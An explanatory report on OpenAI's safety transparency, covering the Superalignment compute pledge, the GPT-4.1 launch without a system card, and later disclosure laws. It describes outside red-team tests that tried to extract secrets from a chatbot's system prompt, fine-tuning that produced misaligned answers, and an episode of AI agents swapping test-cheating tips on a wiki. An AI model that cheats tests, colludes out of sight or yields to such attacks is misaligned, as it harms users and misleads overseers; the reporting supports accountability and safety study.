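Epoch AI could check o3's mathematics score by running the model itself. Outsiders can't run a similar test to check a promise about how OpenAI allocates its computing power, or safety results it never published. TechCrunch had a single unnamed source for its story on the Superalignment computing pledge and a one-sentence explanation from OpenAI for its story on the missing GPT-4.1 safety report.

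### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". On the plainest reading, that meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later.

The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. TechCrunch then reported, citing a person on the team, that OpenAI had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, kept that attribution when it repeated the report. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI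 safe* cited TechCrunch for the claim that the 20% "never manifested", without mentioning that TechCrunch had relied on one person.

On 21 May, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) provided better evidence, drawing on about six sources who knew the team's work and could describe how the refusals happened. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. Researchers could request extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

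This is good support for TechCrunch's source on the refusals, though it may not add six new witnesses. All the sources were anonymous, so TechCrunch's could be one of Kahn's, and people close to a team that has just been shut down may well feel aggrieved. They had a reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested equity from former staff who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike did speak publicly, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and didn't dispute the point about compute.

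Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Altman, but another said it had been short of compute from the start.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team would have been due a little over 4% by the time it closed, so a total far below 20% doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI could also argue that it had promised the compute to superalignment work, not to one team, and that it had until 2027 to deliver. That would be a strange way to treat a public pledge, but the wording allows it. TechCrunch's narrow claim, that OpenAI often refused requests for a fraction of the compute, is therefore better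 supported than Kahn's headline claim that OpenAI "never delivered".

Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike's criticism with a joint post that promised "rigorous testing" and emphasized testing models under development more than theorizing about future ones. Eleven months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing any safety tests.

### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller versions, mini and nano. At first it offered them only through its API, the interface that lets other companies build its models into their own software. Wiggers covered the launch in *OpenAI's new GPT-4.1 AI models focus on coding*.

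When TechCrunch asked about the system card, OpenAI replied that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and that it would not publish a separate card. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, quoted the reply the next day. Some later accounts were less precise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 as launched "before publishing its safety report", which suggests the report was merely late.

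OpenAI's own launch figures are a fair test of its reason. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compares the model with the company's other models, though not with any rival's:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 (high) | o3-mini (high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
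| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| MultiChallenge (following instructions over a long conversation) | 38.3% | 27.8% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 39.9% |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 87.4% | 81.0% | 88.2% | 92.2% | 93.9% |

GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on all five, but it trailed both reasoning models on everything except software. There it had the highest score of any model in the comparison, and OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding". (OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 software problems because they would not run on its systems. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 52.1%, which is still the highest.)

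Whether GPT-4.1 counts as a frontier model depends on the definition. It led the comparison in software but probably didn't match the most advanced models overall, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that it wasn't a frontier model under the Seoul commitments.

OpenAI's case is weaker under the 2023 White House commitments. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked to explain the policy, cited a 2023 company post about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the same words used in the White House text. If that threshold stayed at about the level of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 exceeded it, so OpenAI's answer works only if the threshold has risen since 2023.

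OpenAI had also used the "frontier model" label inconsistently. It launched deep research without a system card, and when it published the card later, it described the tool as a frontier model, according to Obsolete. It published no card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Developers who used GPT-4.5 had a more practical complaint. OpenAI told them it would switch that model off in the API in July and offered GPT-4.1 as the cheaper replacement, but they had no refusal figures for GPT-4.1 to compare with those for GPT-4.5. In GPT-4.5's system card, OpenAI had reported that the model refused unsafe requests about as reliably as GPT-4o and o1 but was more likely to refuse harmless ones.

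The spokesperson also gave CyberScoop a better reason, from the new Preparedness Framework, which prioritizes releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" for severe harm that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. o1 was already on sale and scored higher than GPT-4.1 on science questions, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to give a would-be weapon maker much new help. This is a sensible reason not to repeat every expensive test, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not publish the results of the cheaper ones.

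Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took much the same view two days after the launch. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4.1 added very little risk to what was already available, and assumed OpenAI's safety testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini. But Mowshowitz "could find zero mention" of safety in what OpenAI had published about the model, and hated the precedent. Even one sentence saying that OpenAI had run its usual tests and found nothing new would have been an improvement. Without it, customers had to assume that GPT-4.1 had the same safeguards as OpenAI's other models. Mowshowitz also pointed out that a cheaper, faster model can make some kinds of misuse worthwhile for the first time, even if it has no new abilities.

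OpenAI said in its launch post that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API. A month later, it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users.

### The clause on rivals

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework the day after it launched GPT-4.1. Under the clause on rivals with weaker safeguards, OpenAI said it would adjust its own safeguards only after confirming that the risks had really changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

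These are real limits, and outsiders can hold OpenAI to its promise to announce a change. One argument for the clause itself is that strict safeguards at one company may prevent little harm if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But OpenAI itself decides whether all the conditions are met, at a time when it has a commercial reason to decide that they are.

The clause also depends on knowing what safeguards the rival has, which was not easy in April 2025. Obsolete noted that Google had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model on the market. Without such reports, it is harder to tell whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

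OpenAI did not use the clause for GPT-4.1, which it had not rated as high-risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was more concerned about a promise missing from the new version. OpenAI had earlier promised to test models it had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Adler was happy overall to see an update and accepted that people could disagree about the need for such tests, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped the commitment.

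### Two outside tests of GPT-4.1

Wiggers wrote about the model again on 23 April, in *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 may be less aligned than the company's previous AI models*. An aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend. The story covered tests by two outside teams, which measured quite different things.

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher who led one of the teams, explained the method in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk dated the same day as the story (Evans, 2025). The team fine-tuned a model on examples in which a novice asks for simple code and gets code with an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model neutral questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AI. Its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice, or admiration for Nazis.

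The team ran several comparisons to find the cause of the misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code showed none. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code showed almost none if the user in the examples had asked for it and given a reason. The cause therefore seems to be the deception in the examples rather than the insecure code itself. Evans suggested that the training rewards a model for becoming slightly more malicious in general, because a malicious assistant is more likely to write such code and nothing in the examples discourages malice.

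The team published its results for GPT-4o in February. In unpublished results from April, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after the same training. This is worrying for companies that fine-tune the model on data they haven't checked. But the team had to train GPT-4.1 on bad examples first, so the result is not evidence that the model as sold is hostile to its users. Wiggers's headline needs the words "may be", and even with them, someone who read only the headline would get the wrong idea of what the team had tested.

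The other test came from SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems. SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) used the model without fine-tuning. The company set up a chatbot for a fictional financial firm and wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. The prompt contained a fake administrator login and a payment token, with an instruction never to reveal them. SplxAI then ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks in 11 categories, including phishing, harmful content and attempts to draw the chatbot off topic. It concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

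SplxAI's report is inconsistent about which prompt produced the threefold figure. According to its summary, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o with the original prompt, and three times as many after the team edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice. The body of the report attributes the threefold result to the original prompt. In either case, a business can't judge how worried to be from the ratio alone, since 3 failures against 1 and 600 against 200 are both threefold.

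The company also had a commercial interest in the result. It ran the attacks on its own platform, which it promotes in the report. It keeps the full list of attacks private as intellectual property, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

OpenAI's prompting advice explains at least part of the difference. OpenAI warned in its launch post that GPT-4.1 "can be more literal" and recommended explicit, specific prompts but, as SplxAI complained, did not mention having to change existing prompts. A model that takes instructions literally may do exactly what a developer asks and still fail to infer what the developer would want it to refuse. Dominik Jurinčić, who co-wrote the SplxAI report, told CyberScoop that "explaining 'everything else' explicitly is very hard". Better instruction following, which OpenAI was advertising, probably made some old prompts less safe.

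When SplxAI wrote a new prompt from scratch, following OpenAI's guide, GPT-4.1 resisted attacks much better. Jurinčić said this took the team four to five hours. So the threefold figure applies when a company switches models and keeps its old prompt or edits it lightly. Many companies would do that, so the warning is useful, but the figure doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 is three times less safe when a developer sets it up well.

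Later testing by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also suggests a smaller difference. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would cooperate with human misuse, and that both often looked somewhat more concerning than its own Claude models. A system card could have helped answer SplxAI's question, because OpenAI's cards usually compare a new model's resistance to such attacks with that of earlier models. The card would probably not have included an experiment like Evans's.

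### What OpenAI publishes now, and what the law requires

In May 2025 OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that it covers how often models make things up, produce harmful content, follow instructions and give in to attempts to bypass their rules. The hub included GPT-4.1, which gave the public some of OpenAI's own safety figures for the model about a month after its release. OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to post, and the subjects Engadget listed don't include help with weapons or hacking. The hub opened soon after the criticism over GPT-4.1, but the timing alone doesn't show that reporting by TechCrunch or anyone else led to it.

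By 2026 OpenAI was publishing full system cards for models well short of its best. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a quick-answering model that OpenAI says does worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on cybersecurity tests, even at the highest reasoning setting. The model might have gone without a card under the reasoning OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1, but OpenAI tested it for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. It was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both of the Framework's categories for those risks.

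The card also reports some results that were worse than the previous Instant model's. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of acceptable responses fell from 87% to 70% for gore and from 86% to 81% for sexual content. OpenAI also reported that the new model was worse at resisting attempts to get round its rules, though it called that result provisional. GPT-4.1's customers didn't get comparisons like these at launch.

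OpenAI still decides how much to publish about most models, but two state laws now set a minimum for some. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that both laws call for private periodic reports, and that developers have little guidance on what to disclose about models they use only internally.

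Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had not disclosed an episode in which its AI agents used a little-visited wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the episode.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a system card. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used the same threshold. This is a much firmer test than "frontier" in the Seoul text, because a developer can't argue that a model above the threshold doesn't count.

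Outsiders can't apply the test to GPT-4.1, however, because OpenAI has never said how much computing power it used to train the model. GPT-4.1 may fall below the line, since OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "large" and "compute-intensive" and sold GPT-4.1 as a much cheaper substitute. But a model that costs less to run doesn't always take less computing power to train. If GPT-4.1 does fall below the line, OpenAI could release it in California today without a report. If not, OpenAI would have to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which would not normally include a chatbot giving away a bank's payment token.
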